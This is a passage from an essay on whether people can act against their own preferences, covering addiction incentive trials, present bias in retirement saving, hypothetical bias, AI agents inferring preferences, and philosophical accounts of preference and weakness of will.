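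Researchers have tested whether financial rewards help people with addictions abstain. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues reported a trial with 40 people dependent on cocaine. All received counselling, and half also earned vouchers for goods when their urine tests showed no cocaine. Over 24 weeks, the people with vouchers stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, compared with 6 weeks for the others. In 2009 Kevin Volpp and colleagues reported a trial with 878 smokers at a large American company, half of whom were offered up to $750 to quit. Nine to twelve months after joining, 14.7 per cent of those with the offer had quit, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Six months later, after the payments had ended, the figures were 9.4 and 3.6 per cent.

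Threats seem to work too. American doctors with drug or alcohol problems can often keep their licences only if they pass random drug and alcohol tests for years. In one large follow-up, about four in five of those who completed their monitoring never failed a test. Doctors have more to lose than most people and get better treatment, but their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that addicts are powerless.

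Even tasting a drug does not always make people insensitive to other rewards. In a 2000 laboratory study, Carl Hart and colleagues let users of crack cocaine sample a dose and then choose repeatedly between another dose and five dollars. They often took the money when the dose was small. This counts against the hot mode as Bernheim and Rangel define it, because a small taste of a drug is supposed to be one of the strongest cues that trigger it, and nobody in the hot mode should take the money.

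### What a response to incentives leaves open

These results refute the view that addicts have no control over what they take. Robinson and Berridge also reject that view, accepting that addicts can resist at times and often choose when to take a drug. They contrast addiction with Aristotle's example of a man carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to where he ends up.

But Caplan also concludes that the alcoholic preferred not to put down the glass, because he could have done so. Suppose a student who has slept badly keeps nodding off in a lecture she wants to hear, even though she pinches her arm and sits up straight. She would have stayed awake with a gun to her head, so by Caplan's test she fell asleep because she preferred to. That is wrong, since she was trying to stay awake. The test shows only that she would have stayed awake with a strong enough incentive, which she didn't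 have.

Caplan could fairly answer that falling asleep, unlike lifting a glass, isn't deliberate. But the same problem arises with deliberate acts. The man with the phobia would fetch his bicycle at gunpoint, and the volunteer in Keys's starvation study would have put down the second banana. The gun gives each of them an enormous new reason to act, and fear of it may drive out the craving or the phobia. We can therefore learn little from their behaviour at gunpoint about how they ranked their options without the gun.

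In Bernheim and Rangel's model, people can respond to incentives even if they have no control at all during a craving. Suppose a friend's birthday makes one evening at the bar worth 13.5 to the woman instead of 10. If she is in state 1, going out and trying not to smoke is now worth 83.3, compared with 82 for staying at home, so she goes, with a 50 per cent chance of smoking. Then suppose she is offered a payment worth 5 if she doesn't smoke that night. She would have a 90 per cent chance of earning it at home but only a 50 per cent chance at the bar. Home is now worth 86.5 and the bar 85.8, so she stays in, and her chance of smoking falls to 10 per cent, although she would be just as helpless as before in the hot mode.

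Evidence that smokers respond to prices and taxes therefore doesn't distinguish this theory from Becker and Murphy's, because both predict it. Hart's experiment is more of a challenge to this theory, because his volunteers turned down the drug when it was in front of them. The most likely explanation is that the hot mode is a simplification. Robinson and Berridge instead describe a *motivational compulsion*, an urge that people can sometimes resist and that can still respond to rewards and punishments. A person trying to give up a drug may have to resist it hundreds of times, and a single failure can start a binge.

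Robinson and Berridge add that such an urge does not make people act against their choice, because it "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it." But a person can choose a drug without judging it better, so this does not concede Caplan's point. If the urge changes the woman's choice but not her judgement, her smoking is akrasia as well as override, and she resembles the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who hates his addiction and struggles against it. If the urge changes her judgement too, she prefers to smoke for as long as the craving lasts, and Becker and Murphy are right about that cigarette.

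Trials of payments can't separate these two possibilities, but a trial in which smokers put up their own money gives some evidence about how many people want to be stopped. In 2010 Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported offering smokers in the Philippines a savings account that paid no interest. Customers deposited money for six months and lost all of it if a urine test then showed nicotine. A smoker who could simply decide to stop would gain nothing from the account, and one who preferred to smoke would avoid it. About 11 per cent of the smokers signed up, and a year later, those offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to have quit than those who weren't.

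It is unclear why 89 per cent declined. Some may have preferred to go on smoking, whatever they told their doctors. Others may have wanted to quit but had no savings to spare, or doubted they could quit even with their savings at stake. The people who signed showed only what they wanted that day. As with fear, a better test would be to offer help at the moment of craving, such as asking a smoker who is reaching for a packet whether she would like someone to take it away.

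In Bernheim and Rangel's model, addicts can smoke because they prefer to. A person in the cold mode chooses to smoke whenever the future cost of smoking now, *V*(*s*⁻) − *V*(*s*⁺), is less than *b*/*δ*. For the woman, that cost is 10 and *b*/*δ* is about 1.1, so any cigarette she smokes is a mistake. For a man with a few weeks to live, the future cost may be close to zero. He may crave cigarettes as badly as she does, but he also prefers to smoke them. If his daughter hides his cigarettes, she is keeping him from something he wants, even if she is sure he wants it only because he is addicted. Bernheim and Rangel later proposed a way of ranking a person's options that sets aside only the choices made by mistake.

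## Retirement saving and other gaps between what people say and what they do

A woman starts a new job and takes home a form for joining the company's retirement plan. She thinks she should be saving more, and she means to fill in the form this week, which would take half an hour. Six months later she still hasn't done it. She felt no craving or fear, and no cue put her into anything like a smoker's hot mode. If anything overrode her preference for saving, it was no stronger than the tedium of filling in a form. Alternatively, she may never have cared about saving as much as she says.

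### Plans to save more

In January 2001, researchers asked employees of a large American food company about their 401(k) plan, a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary, often with a matching contribution from the employer. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002) report in *Defined Contribution Pensions* that, on average, the 195 people who gave usable answers thought they should be saving about 14 per cent of their income. Out of every 100, 68 said they were saving too little, and 24 of those 68 planned to raise their contributions within the next few months. According to company records, only 3 of the 24 had done so four months after the survey.

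The same records show that people described their current saving fairly accurately but predicted their future saving poorly. Those who said they saved too little were putting 5.8 per cent of their income into the plan, compared with 9 per cent for those who thought their saving was about right. Choi and colleagues warn that it isn't clear what people mean when they say they save too little. Some may be resolving to save more, while others may mean only that they ought to, as people say they ought to read more novels.

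Some employers instead enrol new employees in the plan automatically and let them leave the plan whenever they like. At three large companies that made this change, between 26 and 43 per cent of employees hired under the old system had joined after six months, compared with between 86 and 96 per cent of those hired under the new one. The gap narrowed as people under the old system signed up, but it was still more than 30 percentage points after three years.

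The default also affects how much people save. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes an employer that raised its default contribution from 3 to 6 per cent of pay. Among employees hired under the lower default, 28 per cent were contributing 3 per cent of their pay one to two years later, and 24 per cent were contributing 6 per cent. Among those hired under the higher default, 4 per cent were contributing 3 per cent of their pay, and 49 per cent were contributing 6 per cent. Matching contributions had less influence than the default, as participation fell by only 8 percentage points when an employer with automatic enrolment stopped offering them.

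If an economist inferred these employees' preferences from the company's records, people hired in December would appear to care little about old age and people hired in January a great deal, because the company switched to automatic enrolment between the two dates. Many employees would evidently have stayed out under one system and stayed in under the other, even though they had the same options, and the Weak Axiom forbids this kind of inconsistency. Doing nothing is therefore weak evidence of what employees prefer, whether they stay enrolled or never join, so the success of automatic enrolment doesn't prove that people wanted to save.

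A third system, *active choice*, gives better evidence. It has no default, and each new employee has to say by a deadline whether they want to join. Beshears and colleagues studied a large employer that abandoned this system and let people sign up in their own time. Participation in the third month of employment had been 28 percentage points higher under active choice, and employees who could sign up in their own time took two and a half years to reach the same level. Many of them, it seems, would have joined sooner if they had been required to decide. Like a nurse's offer to hold a frightened patient's arm, the deadline prompts people to say what they want at the moment when they have to act.

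### Why the form waits until tomorrow

The usual explanation of such delays is present bias, which Read and van Leeuwen also used to explain why people gave up fruit for chocolate. Economists describe it with two numbers, *β* and *δ*, each greater than 0 and no greater than 1. A cost or benefit that arrives today counts in full. One that arrives *t* days from now is multiplied by *βδ*ᵗ, so the weights run:

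1, *βδ*, *βδ*², *βδ*³, …

The factor *δ* represents ordinary impatience and shrinks a benefit a little more for each day of waiting. The factor *β* applies once to everything that happens after today. If *β* is 1, a person who plans on Monday to do something on Wednesday will still want to do it on Wednesday unless they learn something new, but if *β* is less than 1, they may change their mind even without new information.

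*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with *β* = ½ and *δ* = 1. A task takes 4 units of effort on the day and brings 6 units of benefit the day after. Suppose the task is the woman's form. On Monday she considers filling it in on Tuesday. The effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the plan is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1, and she adopts it. On Tuesday the effort is immediate, so filling in the form is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1. She leaves it, but doing it on Wednesday now looks worth 1. She can go on like this indefinitely, sincerely intending each day to do it the next.

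With these numbers a deadline would not help her, because on the day itself she would rather never fill in the form than do it then. The results of active choice suggest that many employees are in a different position. Suppose that joining is worth 20 to her, less 1 for every day she waits, because she misses some of her employer's contributions. On Monday she compares:

- Filling in the form today: −4 + ½ × 20 = 6
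- Filling it in tomorrow: ½ × (−4 + 19) = 7.5
- Never filling it in: 0

Tomorrow looks best, so she waits. On Tuesday, filling in the form that day is worth 5.5 to her and leaving it until Wednesday is worth 7, so she waits again. If her employer set a deadline of Monday evening, she would fill in the form on Monday, because 6 is better than nothing. Without present bias she wouldn't need the deadline, since filling it in on Monday would be worth 16 and on Tuesday only 15.

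She can keep postponing only because she mispredicts her own behaviour. On Monday, filling in the form five days later is worth ½ × (−4 + 15) = 5.5 to her, which is less than filling it in at once. If she realised that putting it off that day would mean putting it off for at least five days, she would fill it in immediately.

People with present bias do what they prefer at the time, as Bernheim and Rangel pointed out about addiction. The woman ends up going months without a pension, which she has never preferred, but she didn't choose that outcome on any particular day. It would be akrasia if she sat down with the form, judged it better to finish it now even allowing for the tedium, and went to make coffee instead. People often describe their procrastination that way, and the company's records would look the same in both cases.

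*Serenity Now* (2020) offers an alternative to present bias, explaining the failure to follow through on saving plans by a combination of financial anxiety and delayed optimism. It recommends linking retirement accounts to a second account that is easier to withdraw from. Someone worried about next month's rent has a good reason to keep money accessible, whatever they hope to do next year.

The economist Taha Choukhmane has argued that the delay may be sensible. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, summarise his model, in which changing a contribution costs an employee the equivalent of $250 in time and trouble. Employees who leave early often lose their employer's contributions, so a new recruit who may not stay long has little reason to hurry. The model can also explain why active choice works, since joining is no extra trouble if everyone has to fill in a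 form anyway. But $250 is a lot for half an hour's work, and the model doesn't explain the survey at the food company. Employees with a good reason to wait would not have expected to act within a few months and then failed to.

### When a choice is a poor guide

Beshears and colleagues (2008) list five circumstances in which people's choices are likely to mislead an observer about their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing, and choices over time. A retirement plan form left in a drawer is an example of passive choice, and present bias falls under choices over time.

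Participation in retirement plans is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional investment funds an employer offers, even though employees can ignore the extra ones. Two companies offered a single preset combination of contribution and investments to employees who hadn't joined, while leaving every other option open. Participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points. The simpler form probably didn't make these employees care more about their old age.

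People learn from experience to avoid some mistakes. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time they pay a fee, they become less likely to pay it again the next month. Their early fees reflect mistakes rather than preferences. But people retire only once, and by the time they learn whether they saved enough, they can do little about it. They also don't seem to learn much from other people's misfortunes. After employees of the energy company Enron lost retirement savings that they had invested heavily in its shares, workers at other firms hardly reduced their holdings in their own employers.

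Choices influenced by marketing are harder to judge. Some funds that track the same list of American shares charge about ten times as much as others, and investors who pay the higher fee get little for it. Beshears and colleagues are less concerned about someone who buys Coke despite preferring Pepsi in a blind tasting, since she may enjoy a drink more when it comes from a Coke bottle.

In most of these cases people are confused, ill-informed or inattentive, and nothing overrides their preferences. In surveys, employees on average rate their employer's shares as safer than a diversified fund. An employee who puts all her savings into those shares for that reason wants security but has a false belief about how to get it. An economist who infers from her choice that she likes risk is mistaken.

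A preference for spending money now can't explain some low contributions. Americans over 59½ can withdraw money from a 401(k) without a penalty, and some plans let them do so while they are still working. If their employer matches contributions, they can pay money in, collect the match and withdraw their own money, which leaves them with as much to spend as before and more in the account. About half the older employees studied in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, by Choi, Laibson and Brigitte Madrian, contributed too little to collect the whole match. The researchers explained the match in a short survey, but this did not lead employees outside the plan to join.

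Other evidence suggests that people eventually act on their intentions to save even without a default, and that they undo some of the saving a default produces. Choi and colleagues' 2024 analysis compared about 62,000 employees hired just after nine companies introduced automatic savings policies with about 56,000 hired just before. Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6 per cent of income, partly because employees without it increased their own contributions over the following years, and partly because people changed jobs often and withdrew 42 per cent of their balances when they left. Some companies also raised contributions each year unless employees objected, and only 43 per cent of employees accepted the first increase.

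Declining an increase takes some effort, so it is better evidence of what a person wants than staying at a default is. The withdrawals are more ambiguous. Someone who has just lost a job may need the money, and someone who has found a better one may be showing present bias again. Employers can also pay out small balances without the employee asking. However, the slow rise in voluntary contributions gives some support to the people who said in the food company's survey that they meant to save more, and some of them may have been wrong only about when they would do it.

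### The case against believing what people say

Economists have traditionally dismissed answers like these as *cheap talk*. An employee can say she will save more without giving anything up, but she has less to spend if she actually does. They argue that any inaccuracy is therefore likely to be in what she says rather than in what she does.

She may also want approval. Caplan, the economist who proposed the test with a gun, thinks that much talk of poor self-control comes from this wish rather than from inner conflict. He imagines a drunk who has lost his wife and children and sincerely prefers whiskey to them. People will be horrified if he says so but will give him some pity if he says he was a fool, and he can keep drinking either way. The employees' answers fit this pattern rather well, since someone who says "I save too little, but I'm about to change that" is both admitting a fault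 and asking for credit for correcting it.

People overstate their preferences even when they have no obvious fault to hide. Economists often value things that have no market price, such as a clean lake, by asking people how much they would pay for them. To check the answers, researchers compare the amounts people name when the payment is imaginary and when it is real. People tend to name larger amounts when it is imaginary, which is called *hypothetical bias*. Economists who pooled 29 experiments estimated in 2001 that people overstate their preferences by a factor of about three.

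That average overstates the typical case. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, compiled 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method to measure imaginary and real payments. The imaginary payment was 2.6 times the real one on average, but the median ratio was only 1.35, because people in a few studies greatly overstated what they would pay, once by a factor of 25. The bias was small for small sums. In their simplest model, someone who says they would pay $10 would actually pay about that much, while someone who says $32.50 would pay about half. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two.

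So people do exaggerate, but probably not by enough to explain the savings survey, in which eight people planned to contribute more for every one who did. The comparison is loose because the experiments measured sums of money and the survey counted people. The questions also differ, since a person who names too high a price for a clean lake is overstating how much she wants it, while an employee who says she'll raise her contribution next month may want to as much as she says but be wrong about what she will do.

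Beshears and colleagues object to ignoring what people say they want, though they accept that it should not be taken at face value. A wish for approval can influence what people do as well as what they say, so it is no reason to trust behaviour alone. Statements can even help to identify unreliable choices. In one experiment, people who chose index funds with low fees were more confident in their choice than people who chose ones with high fees.

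### Alexander's reply to the cynic

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues against the cynical explanation of procrastination in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009). The cynic says that a student who spends the evening on the internet and claims he would rather be studying really prefers the internet, and says otherwise because studying is respectable. Alexander reports that he has never consciously thought that he would rather browse and should trick people into believing he wanted to study. He has also tried techniques for overcoming procrastination without telling anyone. He adds that dieters don't generally bring out the cupcakes as soon as they are alone, and feel guilty if they do.

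A cynic can respond that people deceive others best when they have first deceived themselves. Alexander agrees, but thinks the cynic and the person he calls naive then both accept that the student consciously believes he wants to study and that some unconscious part of his mind keeps him on the internet. The cynic calls the unconscious preference real and the conscious belief a false signal, while the naive person calls the conscious preference real and says something is hijacking the student's actions. Alexander concludes that they disagree only about which part of the mind deserves sympathy. He sides with the conscious mind because it can reason and has moral views and experiences.

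A student who secretly installs a program to block websites gets no approval for it, which is a good argument against the simplest form of cynicism. Caplan would point to how few people use Stickk, a website where they can put money at stake on keeping a resolution. Alexander answers that whatever keeps the student from studying would also keep him from signing up. This is a fair defence, but it makes his view hard to test, because he can explain both signing up and not signing up.

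He also goes too far in treating the two views as equivalent. They agree about what the student says and does, but not about what he would do if his flatmate came in while he was browsing and offered, in private, to take the laptop until morning. If the student hands it over with relief, the cynic has to explain why an unconscious preference strong enough to keep him online all evening gave way so easily.

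The woman with the form consciously decides to do it tomorrow, so her delay can be explained without the conflict between conscious and unconscious parts of the mind that both views also assume. A reader of Alexander's post similarly described his own procrastination, saying that he wanted to have done his homework but didn't want to be doing it. Someone can truthfully say he wants to have done his homework and still put it off because he doesn't feel like doing it.

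### Telling and showing

Even people with every reason to be honest can struggle to say what they want. A traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with a very long layover, which she would never have chosen but didn't think to rule out. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether such an agent could learn what people want better from their choices than from their words in *Should I State or Should I Show?*.

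In one study, 267 American adults chose from thirteen pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could earn money from the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write carefully. One copy of a language model received each person's thirteen choices and another received the written instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose from thirteen new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71 per cent. With no information about the person, the model was right 65 per cent of the time. With just two past choices from the harder problems, it did as well as with the instructions.

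Participants seem to have struggled to put what they wanted into words. When the language model wrote the instructions after seeing a person's choices, the predictions were right 73 per cent of the time, though its instructions were also more than six times as long as the participants'. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of them and instructions for 28 per cent, but when asked to pick one, those for whom it made a difference did little better than chance.

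An advantage of three percentage points is small, and it comes from a setting that favours choices. Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person chose later. That is reasonable for lotteries, where people had little reason to regret their choices or put them off, but it would give the wrong result for the woman with the form. An agent that had watched her for six months would correctly predict that she would leave the form in the drawer, and if it acted on that prediction, she would have no pension. An agent that had only her statement would enrol her. Ellis and Huang note that present bias makes it unclear which preferences an agent should follow. In their tests, when a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent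 of the time.

### People who have no preference

All these comparisons assume that people have a preference that their words and choices can express, but some employees may not have one. *Nudging to donate organs* considers this possibility for the decision to become an organ donor, which defaults also strongly affect. People may have no settled ranking of donating and not donating, and follow the default because they take it as advice from someone who knows more. Or their preference may depend on the advice, because they want to do whatever the experts recommend. In either case, the default would not have made them act against their preferences.

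In tests of language models, the measured gap between what models say and what they choose can depend heavily on whether "no preference" is an allowed answer. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models to endorse or reject general principles and then to choose in particular situations, allowing only two answers each time, and found many mismatches. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked sixteen values for each of 24 models, first by its answers to abstract questions and then by its choices in dilemmas. When they allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one model. When they also allowed those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because the researchers left neutral answers out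 of the rankings and had few others to use. In the social bias tests in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), by contrast, a neutral option rarely changed the results by more than 5 percentage points. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that a choice in an imaginary dilemma is not a revealed preference, and made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose.

Active choice has the same weakness when used to test what employees want. Because they must say yes or no, some who join may be indifferent and tick the box that looks more responsible. An employer could find out by adding a third box for people who don't mind either way. Neither enrolling those people nor leaving them out would go against their preferences.

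## Definitions of preference that allow acting against it

The table compares one person from each of the five cases. Where there is no record of what that person did or knew, the entry draws on other people in the same position.

| | Was there an action? | Did they know what they were doing? | Did incentives change the behaviour? | Did they take precautions or regret it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin jumps back from the snake | No, he jumped before he could decide to | He knew the glass would protect him | Probably not, since people who try to suppress a startle fail | He resolved beforehand not to flinch |
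| A volunteer on a starvation diet eats two bananas | Yes | Yes | Unknown, though hunger strikers hold out for a cause | He struggled to stop and was upset afterwards |
| A man with a phobia leaves his bicycle in the shed | Yes | Yes, though some people with phobias overestimate the danger | Urging gets people closer to what they fear | Some people seek treatment |
| A woman lights a cigarette outside a bar | Yes | Yes | Higher prices and rewards for quitting reduce smoking | Some smokers stake money on quitting |
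| A woman leaves a pension form in a drawer | Yes, if putting something off is an action | She knew she was delaying, but not that it would last for months | Matching contributions help, but less than defaults do | Many employees say they save too little |

Darwin's jump was a reflex rather than an action, so although it overrode his preference, he did not strictly act against it. The other four people did something or put something off, but the table doesn't show whether they preferred to, because neither a response to incentives nor later regret is conclusive evidence of preference.

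Whether people can act against their own preferences also depends on what a preference is. So far, this report has defined a preference as an evaluation of one option as better than another, without specifying what kind of evaluation counts or how closely it has to match what people do. Philosophers have filled in these details differently, and their definitions lead to different conclusions about the bananas, the bicycle, the cigarette and the form.

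### Patterns of choice

If a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, they can't act against it, because whatever they choose becomes part of the pattern. But to infer a preference from choices, an observer also has to know what the person believes. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado, that doesn't mean she prefers wasabi.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists need to know some of what people believe, but only to describe their options. If someone chooses what she believes is a spoonful of avocado, her preference for it can still be nothing more than the fact that she chose it or would choose it again. Thoma's rule is that a description should mention a feature if believing it was present, rather than absent, would change the person's choice. Her example is someone who drinks coffee one morning but tea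 the next, to stay calm before an important meeting. Both choices fit a single preference ranking because the description of the options includes the meeting.

This rule limits how far options can be redescribed to make choices look consistent, since the day of the week counts as part of an option only if it affects what the person chooses. But every influence the person is aware of also counts. The woman outside the bar smokes when a friend holds out a packet and refrains when nobody does. She can see the packet and it affects her choice, so under this rule she prefers to smoke when a friend is holding one out. The man with the phobia prefers to leave his bicycle behind when there is a spider next to it. The woman with the form prefers to join the pension plan when she has to answer by a deadline, and to stay out when she doesn't. So none of them has acted against a preference, however hard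 they struggled.

Thoma sees advantages in saying nothing about what causes a choice. Economists can then apply one theory to people who make decisions in very different ways, without waiting for psychologists to agree on how decisions work. An economist who wants to know how much a tax will reduce smoking may not care whether smokers are happy with what they do.

In 2024 the philosopher Lukas Beck objected that Thoma's rule relies on facts about motivation, which it was supposed to leave out. The description of the tea should include the meeting but not the colour of the cup, and the obvious reason is that the woman cares about staying calm and not about cups. So an economist has to find out what motivates her before deciding which features to include. Beck also defends an older objection, that a preference can't explain a choice if the preference is just the choice itself. "He ordered the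 falafel because he preferred it" would then mean only that he ordered it because he ordered it.

Thoma could answer that economists can find the relevant features by trial, changing the cup one day and the meeting the next, without asking why either matters. That may be enough to predict how much tea people drink, but it isn't enough in the cigarette case, because the packet could affect the woman in two ways. It might make smoking seem more worthwhile to her, or it might set off an impulse she would much rather not have. She would smoke more often either way, but only the impulse would move her against her preference.

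Daniel Hausman raises a different problem for defining preferences by what people would choose. Someone who has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade may still prefer the toast. Saying that they would choose it is a prediction, which relies on their existing tendency to pick the toast if they believe they can have either. Hausman thinks this tendency, which depends on what the person believes, is already a state of mind.

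### Everything that bears on the choice

Hausman holds that a preference is a *total subjective comparative evaluation*. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, whereas a person can want something without comparing it to anything. It is subjective because it ranks the options as the person understands them. It is total because it covers everything that bears on the choice, apart from what the person believes and is able to do. If Jill ranks two jobs by how much she would enjoy them, her ranking is only partial, unless enjoyment is all she cares about. A total ranking need not be careful, and parts of it can rest on a whim.

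Hausman thinks economists already use preferences in this sense, because they explain choices only by beliefs, constraints and preferences. Hunger must then act through one of these. The volunteer who ate the bananas had no false beliefs about them. If hunger had been a constraint, he would have been unable to leave them alone, but he managed to stop. So hunger presumably made him prefer eating the bananas to keeping to the diet. On this reading, someone who knows their options never chooses against a preference, which also follows from Samuelson's definition.

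But Hausman sometimes describes the total as everything that influences the choice apart from beliefs and constraints, and sometimes as all the considerations that the person finds relevant. These usually coincide, but they may not have in the grocery. The volunteer surely found it relevant that he was hungry and that a banana would help, but he could have taken this into account and still ranked the diet first. If hunger then pulled him further towards the bananas than he thought it should, the extra pull influenced his choice without his counting it as a reason. This extra pull corresponds to the excess in Loewenstein's formula.

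The volunteer preferred to eat if the total includes the extra pull, but he preferred the diet if it includes only what he found relevant. In the second case, hunger kept him from acting on his preference. Under this narrower definition, the man in the shed and the woman outside the bar can also count as acting against their preferences, provided that fear and craving moved them more than they thought was warranted. The woman with the form can't, because the tedium of filling it in today was relevant to her, and each day she ranked doing it tomorrow above doing it at once.

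If preferences are defined as the narrower total, which leaves out some influences on choice, economists can no longer predict choices from beliefs, constraints and preferences alone. They also need something like Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode. Hausman keeps the broader total because the simpler scheme is so useful to economists. He accepts that it is a poor guide to how people deliberate, and that it explains little when desire and self-command conflict. He also says that most people use "preference" to mean an overall evaluation that can compete with other influences on choice. Cases of acting against one's preferences call for this everyday sense.

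### Choices in normal conditions

A preference might be a disposition to choose one option over another in normal conditions. Fear or craving can keep the disposition from showing, just as a sealed jar keeps a soluble lump of sugar from dissolving. By this definition, the woman outside the bar would prefer to stay off cigarettes because she would refuse one in normal conditions, and the conditions on Tuesday evening were not normal. The definition keeps the link between preference and choice that Samuelson wanted and still allows people to act against their preferences.

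It is hard to say which conditions are normal, though. They can't just be the usual ones, because someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day may crave one for most of their waking life, and Keys's volunteers were hungry for about six months. The pension plan is no easier to judge, because automatic enrolment and sign-up forms are both common and neither is abnormal.

If normal conditions mean being calm, rested and well fed, the definition gives the right answer about the cigarette. But it would also disqualify choices people make for good reasons, such as eating lunch early because they are very hungry, or leaving a burning house because they feel uneasy, as the fire lieutenant did.

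Another possibility is that conditions are normal when nothing prevents people from choosing what they prefer, but this uses preference to define preference. Donald Davidson comes close to the same circularity in *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970). He borrows the suggestion that a person wants to do something if, other things being equal, they would do it if they could. He then takes "other things being equal" to allow for cases in which they want something else more. This doesn't harm his argument, which needs only a connection between wanting and acting, but the suggestion would not work as a definition of wanting.

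Even if someone found a good account of normal conditions, a disposition to choose would not be enough for a preference. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on every radio within his reach. He isn't trying to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. The disposition could be steady and show itself when he is calm, rested and well fed. By that definition, he would then prefer radios to be on, and he would be acting against his preference if he managed to walk past one. But if he would rather leave radios alone, he acts against his preference when he turns one on.

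Quinn was attacking the idea that a disposition to do something gives a person a reason to do it. His example also shows that this definition leaves out any evaluation of one thing as better than another. Something similar may be true of Fischman's cocaine users, who kept pressing a button they called worthless.

### Judgements about what is best

Suppose instead that a preference is a judgement that one option is better than another. The woman outside the bar prefers not to smoke because she thinks it would be better not to. This seems to leave plenty of room for acting against a preference, but Davidson shows that the possibility is puzzling. He finds each of these three claims very plausible:

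- If someone wants to do *x* more than *y* and believes they are free to do either, then if they intentionally do one of them, it will be *x*.
- If someone judges that it would be better to do *x* than *y*, they want to do *x* more than *y*.
- People sometimes intentionally do one thing while judging that, all things considered, another would be better.

If the woman judges that refraining would be better, then she wants to refrain more than she wants to smoke. If she wants to refrain more and thinks she can, she won't intentionally smoke. Yet she intentionally lights the cigarette.

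The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people always do what they sincerely think they ought to do, if they can, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008). On his view, a smoker who says she ought to quit either can't help smoking or is only repeating what most people would say she ought to do. Some smokers may well fit one of these descriptions, but others don't seem to. J. L. Austin wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse." In his example, a dinner has exactly one portion of ice cream per guest, and he takes two without snatching them or wolfing them down.

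Davidson keeps all three claims by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. He starts with the weather. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky at night makes it unlikely. A person who sees both shouldn't conclude both that it will almost certainly rain and that it almost certainly won't. Each sign only supports a conclusion relative to that piece of evidence. Davidson thinks reasons for acting work in the same way, and he writes them with the symbol *pf*, for *prima facie*. The woman might accept both of these:

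*pf*(refraining is better than smoking, smoking will damage her health)

*pf*(smoking is better than refraining, smoking will relieve her craving)

They don't contradict each other, because each concerns only what one consideration supports. She can then put together everything she thinks relevant, which Davidson calls *e*, and reach a judgement in the light of all of it:

*pf*(refraining is better than smoking, *e*)

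This is her judgement "all things considered", and it is still conditional on *e*. Only a flat judgement has to match what she wants most, and the weak-willed person doesn't take the further step of judging flatly that refraining is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a person to the detective Hercule Poirot, who may think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. As Tenenbaum reads Davidson, the woman who smokes also accepts the flat judgement that smoking is better. She doesn't contradict herself, but she is irrational because she breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons.

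Davidson therefore explains how akrasia can occur without anyone acting against what they most want. As she strikes the match, the woman prefers to smoke if a preference is a flat judgement, but prefers to refrain if it is a judgement in the light of everything she thinks relevant. The overall preference in the working definition is closer to the second kind of judgement.

Many philosophers doubt that Davidson has covered every case. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to get up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he doesn't: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Unlike Poirot, who is waiting for more evidence, Sam has concluded that abstaining is better, and he drinks anyway. If that can happen, people don't always want most what they judge best. Alfred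 Mele's explanation is that the strength of a desire can be out of proportion to how highly the person rates its object, especially when the object is close at hand. The ice cream, the bananas and the outstretched packet all fit this description.

Mele's explanation makes weakness of will hard to distinguish from compulsion, because a person may not be free to resist a desire that is far stronger than they think it deserves to be. Davidson seems to assume that weak-willed people are not under compulsion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, and there is a large literature on the difference. In a 1977 paper, Gary Watson suggested that a weak-willed person gives in to a desire that ordinary self-control could have resisted, whereas a compelled person's desire is too strong for such control. The difference matters for blame, but not for whether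 the person acted against their judgement. If the woman who smoked judged it better to refrain, she acted against her judgement in either case. The same is true of the volunteer and the man in the shed, and it would be true of the woman with the form if she judged it better to fill it in that day.

People can act against their own judgement out of a sense of duty as well as for pleasure. Davidson describes relaxing in bed and remembering that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up may spoil his sleep, so he judges that he would do better to stay in bed. But the feeling that he ought to brush them is too strong, and he gets up.

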